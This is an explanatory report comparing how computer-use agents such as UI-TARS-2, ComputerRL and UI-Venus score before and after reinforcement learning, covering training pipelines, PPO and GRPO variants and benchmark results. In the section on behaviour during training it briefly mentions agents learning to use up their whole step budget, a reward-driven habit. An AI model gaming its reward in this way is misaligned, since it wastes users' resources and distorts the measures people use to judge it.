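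ByteDance published a test in Minecraft of whether UI-TARS-1.5 does better when it writes out its thoughts before acting. Across 200 mining tasks, the model succeeded in 42% of attempts with written thoughts and 35% without them. Across 100 hunting tasks, the figures were 31% and 25%. These results support the decision to have the model think before acting, but they do not show how much RL improved the thinking, because the team did not run the same comparison on a version trained without RL.

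ByteDance released the weights of a 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS-1.5, which scored 27.5% on OSWorld. The full model scored 42.5%, but researchers had to request access to it.

### The starting model and the machines for UI-TARS-2

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger system. ByteDance started from its own general reasoning model, Seed-thinking-1.6. A vision encoder with 532 million parameters converts each screenshot into a form the language model can use. The language model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts, so 23 billion of its 230 billion parameters are active at a time.

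ByteDance also used all of Seed-thinking-1.6's post-training data to train UI-TARS-2. It observed "substantial transfer" from general-purpose RL to agent tasks in every training cycle. Edward Sun similarly said that ChatGPT agent's skills carried over between different kinds of work. ByteDance did not measure how much this transfer contributed to UI-TARS-2's skill at using a mouse.

ByteDance built a cluster of several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android so that the agent could practice on real interfaces. A manager program assigns a machine to each task for the whole run, so a file that the agent downloads at step 3 is still there at step 30. The program takes the machine back when the run ends, crashes or exceeds its time limit. ByteDance used this platform for annotation, benchmark tests and RL.

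ByteDance ran games in a separate system of web browsers. Each container (an isolated software environment) held several browsers, and the system recovered automatically after crashes. ByteDance rewrote the browser functions that keep time so that games could run faster than normal with the same rules. The team also saved checkpoints so that it could reproduce a game from a known state.

### Thinking aloud and correcting live runs

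ByteDance also needed more human data, especially for Chinese-language software, which public datasets barely covered. It installed a tool on annotators' own computers to record their usual work.

In a pilot study, the team added the reasons for each action after the recording, but found it almost impossible to reconstruct what the annotator had been thinking. They switched to a think-aloud method, in which annotators talked through what they were doing and software matched the speech to the clicks. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices were given tasks they did not know how to do and had to explore, make mistakes or search the web for help. The novice recordings are probably more valuable for training an agent, because it spends a lot of its time in unfamiliar software and expert recordings rarely show someone getting lost.

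After speech recognition, language models rewrote the remarks into coherent reasoning, and the team then varied the wording and "enriched" the reasoning further. This only partly avoids the invented motives of the first UI-TARS, because a model could still turn a person's hesitation into a logical argument.

For supervised fine-tuning, ByteDance switched from having annotators study failed runs afterwards, as they had for the first UI-TARS, to having them correct the model during live runs. At each step, the latest model proposed several thoughts and actions, and the annotator either accepted one or wrote a better one. The computer then carried out the chosen action and immediately showed the result. For example, if the model proposed double-clicking the thumbnail of slide 2 instead of its title, the annotator could redirect the click to the title, and the run would continue from there.

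The technical report calls this supervision "strictly on-policy", meaning that the data come from situations the current model gets into. That description seems too strong, because each time an annotator overrides a bad click, the run moves to a screen the model might not have reached alone, and the run doesn't show where the model's own click would have led. The data are still much closer to what the agent encounters in use than recordings of people working alone, and ByteDance kept updating the model and the tasks so that annotators worked on the model's current weaknesses.

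### The data cycle

ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 in repeated cycles of three stages. In each cycle, the model went through continued pretraining, where it learned to predict a broad mix of text and recorded tasks, then supervised fine-tuning on a smaller, higher-quality dataset, and then RL. Agent data made up a small fraction of the continued pretraining data and a much larger share of the fine-tuning data. The rest was general chat and reasoning data.

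After each round of RL, the new model produced more runs, either alone or with an annotator, and a check labelled each run as good or not. Good runs joined the fine-tuning set and weaker ones joined the pretraining set:

$$D_{\text{SFT}}^{(t+1)} = D_{\text{SFT}}^{(t)} \cup D_{\text{high}}^{(t)}, \qquad D_{\text{CT}}^{(t+1)} = D_{\text{CT}}^{(t)} \cup D_{\text{low}}^{(t)}.$$

Here $t$ is the cycle number, and CT stands for continual pre-training, ByteDance's term for the first stage. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* prints "high" in the second formula where the version above has "low". This is almost certainly a misprint, because in the same sentence the report describes using the lower-quality runs for pre-training.

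Weaker runs can still be useful for training. An attempt that edits slide 3 instead of slide 2 still shows how Impress responds to clicks, and screens from real software are scarce. But pretraining teaches a model to predict whatever comes next, including the wrong click. ByteDance presumably relied on fine-tuning and RL, which it ran more often than pretraining, to correct such errors. It did not report a comparison with a version trained without the weaker runs. It said the share of good runs rose from cycle to cycle but gave no figures.

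### Three kinds of RL task

ByteDance mainly describes using reinforcement learning on two kinds of web task and on games. It wanted tasks that a program could generate in large numbers and whose success could be checked.

In the *GUI-Browsing* tasks, the agent answers hard questions by using a browser and reading screenshots, with no direct access to a search service. To create some of the questions, a program takes facts about a subject from a source such as Wikipedia, and a language model removes the most revealing ones and makes the rest vaguer. In ByteDance's example, the agent must name the record label of a band whose early members came from Dreghorn and Irvine, whose singer had performed with a group from Kilmaurs, and whose lead guitarist left before late 1975. The agent has to combine these clues because none of them identifies the band on its own.

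The other method builds a chain of questions. The program follows a link from one web page to a related subject and writes a question whose answer is that subject. It repeats this from the new page, working each answer into the next question. To solve the finished question, the agent must find every intermediate answer. ByteDance discarded questions that a model could answer from memory or with one search. For the rest, a language model grades the agent's reply by comparing it with the known answer.

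For the *GUI-General* tasks, ByteDance collected 690 websites and had vision-language models identify each site's functions. The models then wrote tasks that use these functions, dropped the very simple ones and combined steps that depend on each other. These tasks have no known answer to check against, so UI-TARS-2 itself judges whether each run succeeded. ByteDance left out every site that requires a login, which rules out email, banking and most web-based office software. The models also wrote the tasks one page at a time, so the training is quite far from work such as reconciling invoices across two accounts.

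The third kind is *games* that run in a browser. ByteDance gathered public mini-games and had language models write new ones. A short script reads the score, level or remaining lives from the game's memory, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Games require long sequences of decisions, and their difficulty is easy to adjust. ByteDance raised it gradually during training.

The final outcome determined most of the reward. In some settings, ByteDance added a reward for correctly formatted output and a penalty based on length, to discourage the agent from stopping too early or running too long. ByteDance did not publish the number of browsing questions or games, or the total number of attempts.

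Most of the web tasks took place in a browser, although the machine cluster could run whole desktops. Any improvement at using desktop software such as Impress therefore had to come largely from transfer.

### Training on partly filled pools

A computer-use agent's runs vary greatly in length. If the training system waits for every run in a batch to finish, most of its machines sit idle while a few long runs finish.

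ByteDance's system keeps a pool of runs in progress and updates the model as soon as enough have finished. For example, if 100 runs are under way and an update needs 32, the system trains on the first 32 to finish, while the other 68 continue and are used in later updates. The technical report compares this method to that of Kimi-Researcher, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The saving has two drawbacks that ByteDance did not quantify. A long run may start under one version of the model and end under another, so parts of it no longer reflect what the current model would do. PPO's clipping makes a moderate mismatch tolerable. Short runs also finish first, so the earliest updates come mostly from quick successes and quick failures.

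### How ByteDance adapted PPO

UI-TARS-2 was trained using PPO with several modifications, most of which come from two earlier methods, VC-PPO and VAPO. The first modification, borrowed from DAPO, replaces the single clipping limit $\epsilon$ with a lower limit, $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$, and an upper limit, $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, so the permitted ratio of an action's new probability to its old one runs from $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ to $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$. ByteDance did not give its values, but if the lower limit were 0.2 and the upper one 0.3, a rare action with a probability of 0.010 could earn credit for rising to 0.013 in one update, where a single limit of 0.2 would have stopped it at 0.012. The looser limit changes nothing for an action that already has a probability of 0.9, because its probability can't rise above 1. The change therefore helps the agent take up unusual actions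 that worked, such as a keyboard shortcut it rarely tries. ByteDance kept the lower limit small so that a few failures would not nearly eliminate an option.

The other modifications concern the advantage. Each change in the value function's prediction, $\delta_t$, is a piece of good or bad news. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) adds up the news that follows an action and gives less weight to news that arrives later:

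$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

This version leaves out a second discount factor that many systems set to 1. If $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate uses only the immediate change in the prediction, so it is steady but wrong whenever the value function is wrong. If $\lambda$ is 1, the estimate uses the actual final reward, which is accurate on average but noisy because it also depends on luck in everything that happened afterwards.

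A fixed $\lambda$ suits one length of run and not another. ByteDance instead sets it from the length $l$ of the sequence in tokens:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

For a run of 200 tokens, $\alpha l$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. For 1,000 tokens, $\alpha l$ is 50 and $\lambda$ is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. The weights in the sum add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which equals $\alpha l$, so an action's advantage mostly reflects the next twentieth of the run, whatever its length.

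| Length in tokens | $\lambda$ | One-twentieth of the run, in tokens | Weight on news 50 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 50 | 36% |
| 5,000 | 0.996 | 250 | 82% |

Suppose the agent opens the wrong slide, and the mistake becomes obvious only after its next thought and action, which take up 50 tokens. With $\lambda$ at 0.90, almost none of the resulting negative signal would reach the wrong click. In a run of 1,000 tokens, ByteDance's formula raises $\lambda$ to 0.98, and about a third of the signal reaches the click.

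The formula also gives the final reward a weight of only about $\lambda^l$ at the first token, which is roughly two parts in a billion at 1,000 tokens and hardly changes for longer runs. The model therefore learns almost nothing about its opening moves directly from whether the task succeeded. It learns about them from the value function's predictions, so this part of training depends on those predictions being good.

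One of the two steps ByteDance took to improve the value function's estimates was *decoupled* GAE, which uses one $\lambda$ for the policy and another for the value function. GAE can also compute the value function's training targets. With a low $\lambda$, the targets for early tokens would depend mainly on the value function's own later estimates, and the effect of the final reward would fade over thousands of tokens. A higher $\lambda$ for the value function lets it learn from the final reward, while the policy keeps a lower $\lambda$, which gives less weight to distant rewards and makes its advantage estimates less noisy. The technical report does not give the value function's $\lambda$ for the main training.

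The other step is *value pretraining*. In early experiments, the value function's predictions often correlated negatively with the rewards, so it tended to give higher values to worse runs. An agent trained on such predictions may learn to avoid good clicks. ByteDance held the policy fixed, for example at the fine-tuned model, and trained only the value function on runs from that policy, with $\lambda$ at 1, until its predictions matched the outcomes reasonably well. RL then started from this value function, and rewards on the browsing questions were higher throughout training than without pretraining.

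### PPO against GRPO

ByteDance also tried GRPO, but PPO reached clearly higher rewards and fluctuated less on both kinds of web task, so ByteDance used PPO for the main training.

The technical report does not explain why PPO outperformed GRPO. Credit assignment is a likely reason, since PPO, unlike GRPO, can assign different credit to each decision in a long run. But the comparison was preliminary and measured reward on the training tasks, and ByteDance did not publish GRPO's settings, including how many attempts it made at each task. PPO's value function also takes memory and computing power, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same total resources. The result gave ByteDance good reason to choose PPO, but it does not show whether PPO would also do better with smaller models or on other tasks.

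### Merging the specialists

ByteDance did not train one model on everything at once. The web tasks, games and tool-based tasks differ in their actions and in how long their runs take, and the team considered joint RL on all of them unstable and too expensive. Instead they made several copies of the same fine-tuned model, trained each on one kind of task, and averaged the results:

$$\theta^{\text{merged}} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \theta^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1.$$

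Each $\theta^{(k)}$ contains all the parameters of one specialist, and $\alpha_k$ is that specialist's share (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the formula for $\lambda$). If a parameter is 0.40 in the browsing specialist and 0.46 in the game specialist, merging the two in equal shares gives 0.43.

Averaging the specialists' parameters can work because they were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Such models often perform well all along the straight line between their parameters, and ByteDance relied on this. Averaging two unrelated networks in the same way would produce a network that doesn't work.

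According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, the merged model performs almost as well as the best specialist in each area. This is a little surprising, because merging four specialists in equal shares would keep only a quarter of each one's change from the common starting point, except where several of them changed in the same direction. ByteDance did not publish the shares or a table of the specialists' scores, so readers can't tell how much performance each specialist lost in the merge.

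The team also tried combining skills more directly by training one model on information-seeking tasks, sometimes with the screen alone and sometimes with the screen plus tools such as a terminal. This model did better on screen-only tasks than a model trained on the same total amount of data with the screen alone, despite having half as much screen-only practice. A value function shared between the two interfaces also predicted rewards more accurately than separate ones. ByteDance concluded that joint training transfers skills better than averaging but takes more compute.

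### What changed during training

Rewards rose steadily on both kinds of web task and on the games as a whole. ByteDance also tracked how the agent's behaviour changed, and some changes differ from what researchers usually see when training models to reason.

*Entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. When RL trains a model on reasoning problems, entropy often falls steadily as the model settles on what works, but it frequently rose in ByteDance's web and game training. The team attributes this to varied, interactive screens, which reward a wide range of strategies and so kept the model exploring.

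The raised clipping limit could also have contributed to the rise in entropy, since ByteDance adopted it to encourage exploration. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because entropy fell throughout the RL on tasks with terminals and other tools, though that training may have used different settings. Rising entropy can mean that the agent has found several ways to finish a task, or that it has become less confident in any of them. Rewards rose as well, which makes the first explanation more likely here.

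The agent's thoughts became shorter on the web tasks, even though both OpenAI and ByteDance had credited RL with improving their agents' reasoning. ByteDance suggests that an agent makes progress on a screen mainly by acting and seeing what happens. Once it can predict the right click, a longer thought adds nothing to the reward. In games, thoughts grew longer when the agent reached a harder level and shrank again as it got used to the level, which supports this account. A length penalty would also shorten thoughts, and the technical report does not specify which tasks had one.

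On the GUI-General tasks, the agent also needed fewer and fewer steps as its rewards increased. ByteDance attributes this to the model having absorbed knowledge of the tasks and exploring less. This is still compatible with the rising entropy, since an agent can know several short routes to the same goal. ByteDance notes that RL often teaches agents to use up their whole step budget instead, and recommends including the number of steps in the reward to prevent this. The agent could still benefit from extra steps, as its OSWorld score rose when testers allowed it more.

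The gains from RL training varied between games. In some, such as *Free-the-key*, the model could barely play at the start and reached a modest score, while in *Shapes* it passed the human reference. Scores often stayed flat for a long time, then jumped when the agent mastered the next part of a game. In *Gem-11* and *Hex-frvr*, rewards levelled off or dropped for a time and recovered only slightly. ByteDance thinks the starting model's reasoning limited progress in these two games and that more training steps alone would not help. This explanation fits the general rule that RL strengthens what a model can already sometimes do, but the team did not test it by repeating the training with a stronger starting model.

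### ByteDance's later agents

In the README for UI-TARS-1.5, ByteDance said it hoped the technology would one day let products such as its chatbot Doubao carry out more complex tasks. In February 2026 it released Doubao 2.0, a general model for what it called the "agent era". The Straits Times' *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'* reports ByteDance's claim that the pro version matches GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in complex reasoning and multi-step tasks at about a tenth of the cost. The article does not describe how ByteDance trained the model.

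Computer use reached Doubao's users on 18 August 2026, when ByteDance launched a virtual desktop for Windows, according to ITBear's *豆包工作任务模式再升级* (2026). Doubao can work on the machine once the user selects and authorises a skill called "operate computer". ITBear's *豆包工作再升级* (2026) reported that by September it could operate both Mac and Windows computers through their graphical interfaces. Doubao may well have inherited methods or data from UI-TARS, but the launches are not evidence that it did. The UI-TARS-2 report from September 2025 therefore remains the best guide to how ByteDance trains a computer-use agent, though the model it describes is now a year old.

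## Experiments that compare models before and after reinforcement learning

To measure what RL adds, researchers must run two versions of the same model, one trained with RL and one without, on the same tasks. ByteDance published such a comparison for UI-TARS-2, and three other projects did so for smaller models built on open weights. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents for the Ubuntu desktop, trained at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents for phones and websites, trained at Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay. *ComputerSD*, from Zhejiang University and Ant Group, compares ordinary GRPO with a version that also gives the model advice on each step.

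The scores in the table are percentages of tasks completed, except for UI-TARS-2's scores on 15 browser games, which ByteDance calculated as percentages of a human player's score. OSWorld and its repaired edition, OSWorld-Verified, test desktop work. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 phone apps, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The last column gives scores before and after RL on tasks outside the main focus of RL training.

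| Base model | RL training tasks | Algorithm | Before RL | After RL | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2 after SFT | Mostly web tasks | PPO | 83.7 (Online-Mind2Web) | 88.2 | 43.0 → 47.5 (OSWorld); 64.6 → 73.3 (AndroidWorld) |
| UI-TARS-2 after SFT | Browser games | PPO | 44.3 (15 games) | 59.8 | No score before RL |
| Qwen2.5-14B after SFT | Desktop tasks | Step-level GRPO with Entropulse | 31.9 (OSWorld) | 45.8 | None |
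| GLM-4-9B after SFT | Desktop tasks | Step-level GRPO with Entropulse | About 29 (OSWorld) | 48.1 | None |
| UI-Venus-1.5, 2B | Phone tasks | GRPO | 45.3 (AndroidWorld) | 59.8 | None |
| UI-Venus-1.5, 8B | Phone tasks | GRPO | 63.5 (AndroidWorld) | 72.7 | None |
| UI-Venus-1.5, 30B | Phone tasks | GRPO | 68.0 (AndroidWorld) | 75.5 | None |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 222 desktop tasks | GRPO | 40.5 (OSWorld-Verified, trained categories) | 48.2 | 23.0 → 21.6 |
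| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 222 desktop tasks | ComputerSD | 40.5 (same) | 47.5 | 23.0 → 27.5 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 222 desktop tasks | GRPO | 47.3 (same) | 52.2 | 31.6 → 30.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 222 desktop tasks | ComputerSD | 47.3 (same) | 55.7 | 31.6 → 35.4 |

In every row, the model scored higher after RL on the kind of task it had practised, with gains of between 4.5 and about 19 points. Two of the four projects did not test the model on held-out tasks, and results from the other two are mixed.

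### UI-TARS-2 against its own fine-tuned version

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* gives the improvement on OSWorld as "nearly 10.5%", which is a relative gain: the score rose 4.5 points from 43.0. The same sentence gives the gain on AndroidWorld as 8.7%, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative gain is 13.5%. The AndroidWorld score therefore rose more on both measures, and about twice as much in points, although the printed figures suggest the opposite.

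The gains amount to about 17 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, 10 of the 116 in AndroidWorld and 13 or 14 of the 300 in Online-Mind2Web. An agent's score varies between runs, and ByteDance gave no margin of error. Lai and colleagues reported a margin of ±1.0 point for their own best OSWorld score. If UI-TARS-2 varies by a similar amount, chance is unlikely to explain its 4.5-point gain on OSWorld. The gain is still modest in practical terms. When ByteDance compressed the finished model to make it respond faster, its OSWorld score fell from 47.5% to 44.4%, a loss equal to about two-thirds of the gain from RL.

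The comparison probably understates RL's total contribution to UI-TARS-2. ByteDance added good runs from each round of RL to the fine-tuning data, so the "before" model had already learned to imitate earlier RL models, and the comparison measures only what the last round added. Measuring the full contribution would require a "before" model whose training data included no runs from RL-trained agents.

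The previous version's scores are consistent with this interpretation. UI-TARS-1.5, which ByteDance had also trained with RL, scored 42.5% on OSWorld and 64.2% on AndroidWorld. The fine-tuned UI-TARS-2 scored about the same, at 43.0% and 64.6%, so nearly all of the improvement between versions on these two benchmarks appeared in the last round of RL. But on Online-Mind2Web, the fine-tuned model was already 7.9 points ahead of UI-TARS-1.5, and RL added another 4.5.

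The "after" score also reflects ByteDance's averaging of several specialists, so the comparison measures RL and averaging together.

The gain on games was larger but uneven. Scores rose in 12 of the 15 games and fell in *2048*, *Gem-11* and *Tiles-master*. *Gem-11* fell the most, from 84.9 to 63.9. *Infinity-Loop* rose from 1.6 to 6.1, against a human score of 6.58, and this accounts for almost 30% of the rise in the average. Without that game, the average gain was about 12 points instead of 15.5. ByteDance drew these games from the same pool it used for RL, so the scores measure how well the agent learned what it practised. It also tested the finished agent on six unfamiliar games, but did not publish the fine-tuned model's scores on them.

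### ComputerRL

Unlike ByteDance, Lai and colleagues broke the gains down by training stage. They also let their agent call an application programming interface (API), a set of functions through which one program controls another, in addition to clicking and typing. For example, the agent could change the title of slide 2 by calling a function that sets it directly, without finding the text box and double-clicking it.

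Language models wrote most of this code. A person supplies some sample tasks for an application, and a model works out which functions the tasks need and which are missing. It then writes the missing functions with the application's Python libraries, tests them and revises them until they pass.

Without further training, GPT-4o scored 11.2% on OSWorld with only the mouse and keyboard and 26.2% when it could also call the extra functions. On office tasks, its score rose from 6.2% to 27.9%. The 15-point gain on OSWorld is larger than the gain from RL in the team's own experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, so ComputerRL's scores are not directly comparable with those of agents that only click and type. Its two base models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4-9B, are text models, and Lai and colleagues list advanced multimodal perception as future work.

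RL required many desktops running at once, but OSWorld's own software used a lot of processing power, lost network connections under heavy load and could not spread its virtual machines over several computers. Lai and colleagues rebuilt it with lighter virtual machines and a central controller, and ran several thousand desktops in parallel. As in ByteDance's system, the model trained on finished attempts while others were still in progress.

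The team began with imitation. It had several commercial models attempt tasks, checked the results with scripts it had written, and kept the successful runs. For tasks that the commercial models solved only some of the time, the team fine-tuned its own model on the successful runs and used it to produce more. For tasks that no model had solved, a program picked a model at random from a pool at every step, so one model might open a menu and another choose the option. This sometimes worked because the models were good at different things. The final set contained more than 180,000 correct steps.

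For RL, the team used a step-level version of GRPO, which gives each step its own reward. The reward is 1 if the attempt succeeded and the step was both correctly formatted and part of the solution. Otherwise, it is 0. The software then compares each step with all the other steps in the group.

This changes the weights when attempts differ in length. Suppose the agent tries the slide task eight times, with two successes of 10 steps each and six failures of 30 steps each. If every step in a successful attempt gets a reward of 1, then 20 steps have a reward of 1 and 180 have a reward of 0. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each step in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +3.0 and each step in a failed attempt gets −0.33. Ordinary GRPO would give +1.73 and −0.58. Long failures therefore increase the advantage of each successful step and reduce the penalty on each failed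 one.

### Entropulse

After several hundred training steps, the agent stopped improving. Its entropy had fallen, so its attempts at a task were almost identical. Such attempts tend to succeed or fail together, and when they do, GRPO has no differences in reward to train on.

Lai and colleagues first tried to fix this by raising PPO's clipping limit, as ByteDance had done. Entropy fell more slowly, but the model also improved more slowly. They then developed Entropulse, which inserts a round of supervised fine-tuning between two rounds of RL. They save every successful attempt from the first round, including those by early versions of the model, then pick some at random for each task and train the current model to imitate them. Because these attempts come from many versions of the model, they contain different ways of doing the same task, and imitating them spreads the model's probability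 over more options. The second round of RL can then select among those options.

The team measured OSWorld scores after each stage for Qwen2.5-14B. Workflow tasks, the hardest category for this model, appear separately:

| Stage | All tasks | Workflow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| After imitation | 31.9 | 10.8 |
| After first RL phase | 42.0 | 16.1 |
| After Entropulse fine-tuning | 41.5 | 18.9 |
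| After second RL phase | 45.8 | 27.2 |

Imitation added 16.7 points, and the later training stages together added 13.9. On workflow tasks, the first phase of RL added 5.3 points and the second added 8.3. Scores on operating-system tasks rose from 54.2% to 83.3% in the first phase, fell to 75.0% after the Entropulse fine-tuning, and only returned to 83.3% in the second phase.

The Entropulse stage also serves as a rough control for the possibility that any further training might have helped. None of the four projects trained a second copy for the same time with supervised learning alone, but in this stage the model received another round of supervised training on its own successful attempts. Its overall score went from 42.0% to 41.5%, and the RL that followed added 4.3 points. More imitation of this kind was evidently not enough to raise the score, though imitation of better or newer examples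 might have helped more.

These stages also show how much a comparison like ByteDance's could miss. Comparing only Lai and colleagues' last fine-tuned model with their final model, RL appears to have added 4.3 points, from 41.5% to 45.8%. Measured from the model that had never been through RL, the gain is 13.9 points. ByteDance's 4.5-point gain for UI-TARS-2 on OSWorld comes from the same kind of late comparison, so it may also understate the effect of RL, though not necessarily by a factor of three.

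To test Entropulse, the team ran the second RL phase with and without it. In both cases they reset the reference model, a saved copy that RL penalises the agent for drifting away from. Rewards on training tasks rose higher with Entropulse, but those rewards don't show how many of the last 4.3 points on OSWorld the agent would have gained from a second RL phase alone.

ComputerRL's best-known result, 48.1% on OSWorld, came from GLM-4-9B, not from the final stage of the Qwen experiment. Lai and colleagues describe it as a 64% gain from RL. This figure is again relative, so it implies a score of about 29% before RL. The same model scored 47.3% on OSWorld-Verified.

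Their comparison table also includes a much smaller gain from another RL method, ARPO, which reuses stored attempts during training. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 26.9% on OSWorld before ARPO and 29.9% after. The starting model had already been through ByteDance's own RL, so a second method may have had less to add.

### Why entropy fell in one system and rose in another

Lai and colleagues treated falling entropy as the main obstacle to longer training, whereas ByteDance often saw entropy rise when it trained UI-TARS-2 on web tasks and games. Neither team tested why their results differed, but their designs suggest some possible explanations.

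The available actions may be one cause of the difference in entropy. Entropy also fell when ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 with terminals and other tools, and ComputerRL's agent could call functions. An agent gains little from keeping several alternatives when one command completes the task, whereas on a web page it can often reach the same result through a menu, a search box or a link. This would explain why ByteDance's tool-using agent behaved more like ComputerRL's agent than like ByteDance's own web agent.

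The range of tasks probably mattered as well. ByteDance generated web tasks for 690 sites, while Lai and colleagues collected their tasks by hand for a desktop with a limited set of applications. An agent that trains repeatedly on the same few programs can settle on a fixed routine for each.

ByteDance's raised clipping limit probably does not fully explain why entropy rose, since a higher limit only slowed the fall in entropy in ComputerRL. ByteDance also returned successful runs to the fine-tuning data, which resembles Entropulse and may have had a similar effect. Each round of RL could then have started from a model with more varied behaviour, but this does not explain why entropy kept rising during the round.

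### Single steps and whole tasks in UI-Venus-1.5

Ant Group compared two kinds of RL on the same models. Its UI-Venus-1.5 models are based on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and have 2, 8 and 30 billion parameters; the largest is a mixture of experts. The team first trained them on 10 billion tokens of interface data, then used *offline* RL, which does not need a running phone or computer.

In offline RL, the model sees a screen from a recording and proposes the next action, so training doesn't require a live device or website. The reward depends on how well the proposal matches the recording: the right type of action, the right text, or a click close enough to the right place. During training, the model got steadily better at single steps, but its success on whole tasks rose and then fell on both phone and web benchmarks.

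According to the *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report*, this happens because rewards for single steps do not teach a model to combine steps into a complete task. As with imitation, the next screen is always the recorded one, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. A developer who tracked only single-step accuracy would have kept training long after the agent began to get worse at completing tasks.

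The team therefore added *online* RL, with complete attempts on live devices. Language models wrote tasks for a list of applications and websites, and the team sorted the tasks into three groups by the number of steps they were likely to need (up to 10, 11 to 20, and more than 20). Each batch included tasks from all three groups. The team used GRPO and computed one advantage for each whole attempt, because they found it hard to tell which actions in a long task were decisive.

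The reward for a successful attempt shrinks if the attempt takes longer than necessary. With $T$ steps, where the shortest success in the group took $T_{\min}$, the team multiplies the reward by

$$\eta^{(T - T_{\min})/T_{\min}},$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\eta$ were 0.9 and the fastest attempt changed the slide title in 5 steps, an attempt with 10 steps would earn 0.9 and one with 15 steps 0.81. The formula also lets GRPO learn from tasks that the agent always completes. Eight successes of different lengths get different rewards, so the agent can go on learning to be quicker. The formula does nothing for tasks on which every attempt fails.

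The team measured AndroidWorld scores after each stage:

| Model size | After first stage | After offline RL | After online RL | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 39.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 | 55.6 |
| 8B | 57.0 | 63.5 | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| 30B | 67.1 | 68.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |

Online RL added more than offline RL at every model size. The largest model gained 0.9 points from offline RL and 7.5 from online RL. Online RL always came second, so the experiment does not show how much it would have added alone. Offline RL may have made online RL easier by raising the success rate first.

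Smaller models gained more points from online RL, but they also had more room to improve. Online RL cut failures by almost the same proportion in each model, 27% for the 2B model, 25% for the 8B model and 23% for the 30B model. ByteDance's gain on AndroidWorld, from 64.6% to 73.3%, also cut failures by about a quarter. Two projects are too few to establish a rule, but the similarity suggests that small models' larger gains do not mean RL suits them better.

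The merging stage combined separate specialists for phones, websites and grounding into one model. Merging lowered the 2B model's AndroidWorld score by 4.2 points and slightly raised the scores of the two larger models. A comparison that used only the released 2B model would therefore understate the phone specialist's gain from online RL.

Ant Group's team also tried to counter low entropy, because they found that fine-tuning and offline RL often left a model too certain of its choices. They added a bonus for varied actions at the start of online RL and gradually reduced it. This bonus is meant to preserve variety from the beginning, whereas Entropulse restores it after it has disappeared. The team did not publish a comparison with and without the bonus.

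### The strongest open models of 2026

The effect of RL is harder to isolate in the open models with the highest scores in 2026, because their developers combined it with several other methods. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Ant Group's next model, which has 27 billion parameters and scored 80.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The general model it started from, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 62.0%. A version with 9 billion parameters went from 41.8% to 70.8%. These gains of 18.5 and 29.0 points combine the effects of every training stage.

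The stages were training on recorded tasks, offline RL and a method called *on-policy distillation*. Online RL on whole tasks, which had given UI-Venus-1.5 its largest gains on AndroidWorld, is not among them. In on-policy distillation, the new model (the student) makes its own attempts, and a specialist model (the teacher) scores every token. For a token $y_t$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t).$$

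If the teacher assigns a click probability 0.6 and the student assigns it 0.3, the advantage is $\log 2$, about 0.69, and training makes the click more likely. The student learns from its own behaviour, as in RL, and gets feedback on every token. But the feedback depends on what the teacher would have done, not directly on the task's outcome.

Ant Group adapted this method for computer use. The thoughts in a response are much longer than the action, but only the action affects the computer. The team therefore turned off the training signal for actions that were already correct and strengthened it where the student had chosen the right type of action but got the details wrong, such as where to click. If the type was wrong, they trained only the choice of type and ignored the coordinates, since coordinates for a scroll are irrelevant when the student should have typed.

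The same training helped much less on longer work. OSWorld 2.0, a 2026 successor to OSWorld, has 108 tasks that can take hundreds of actions. The 27B model went from completing none of them to completing three (2.8%). Its partial score, which gives credit for unfinished work, rose from 3.8% to 13.2%, so the agent got further into the tasks but rarely finished them.

Other open models scored in the same range or lower. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* lists Qwen-UI-Agent-27B at 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified and GUI-Owl-1.5-32B at 56.5%. Qwen-UI-Agent can issue commands directly as well as use the mouse, and according to the report, such differences make the comparison rough. A one-point gap between two of these models is not evidence for either developer's training method.

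### Transfer to tasks left out of training

Many of the scores so far come from tasks similar to those the agents had practised. *ComputerSD* contains the most direct test of whether RL also improves an agent's work in unfamiliar software.

The team divided OSWorld-Verified by category, training on 222 tasks and leaving out 139 that involved either the Chrome browser or several applications at once. Each of the 180 updates used eight attempts at each of four tasks. This made 5,760 attempts in total, or about 26 per training task. The team tested each model three times and averaged the scores.

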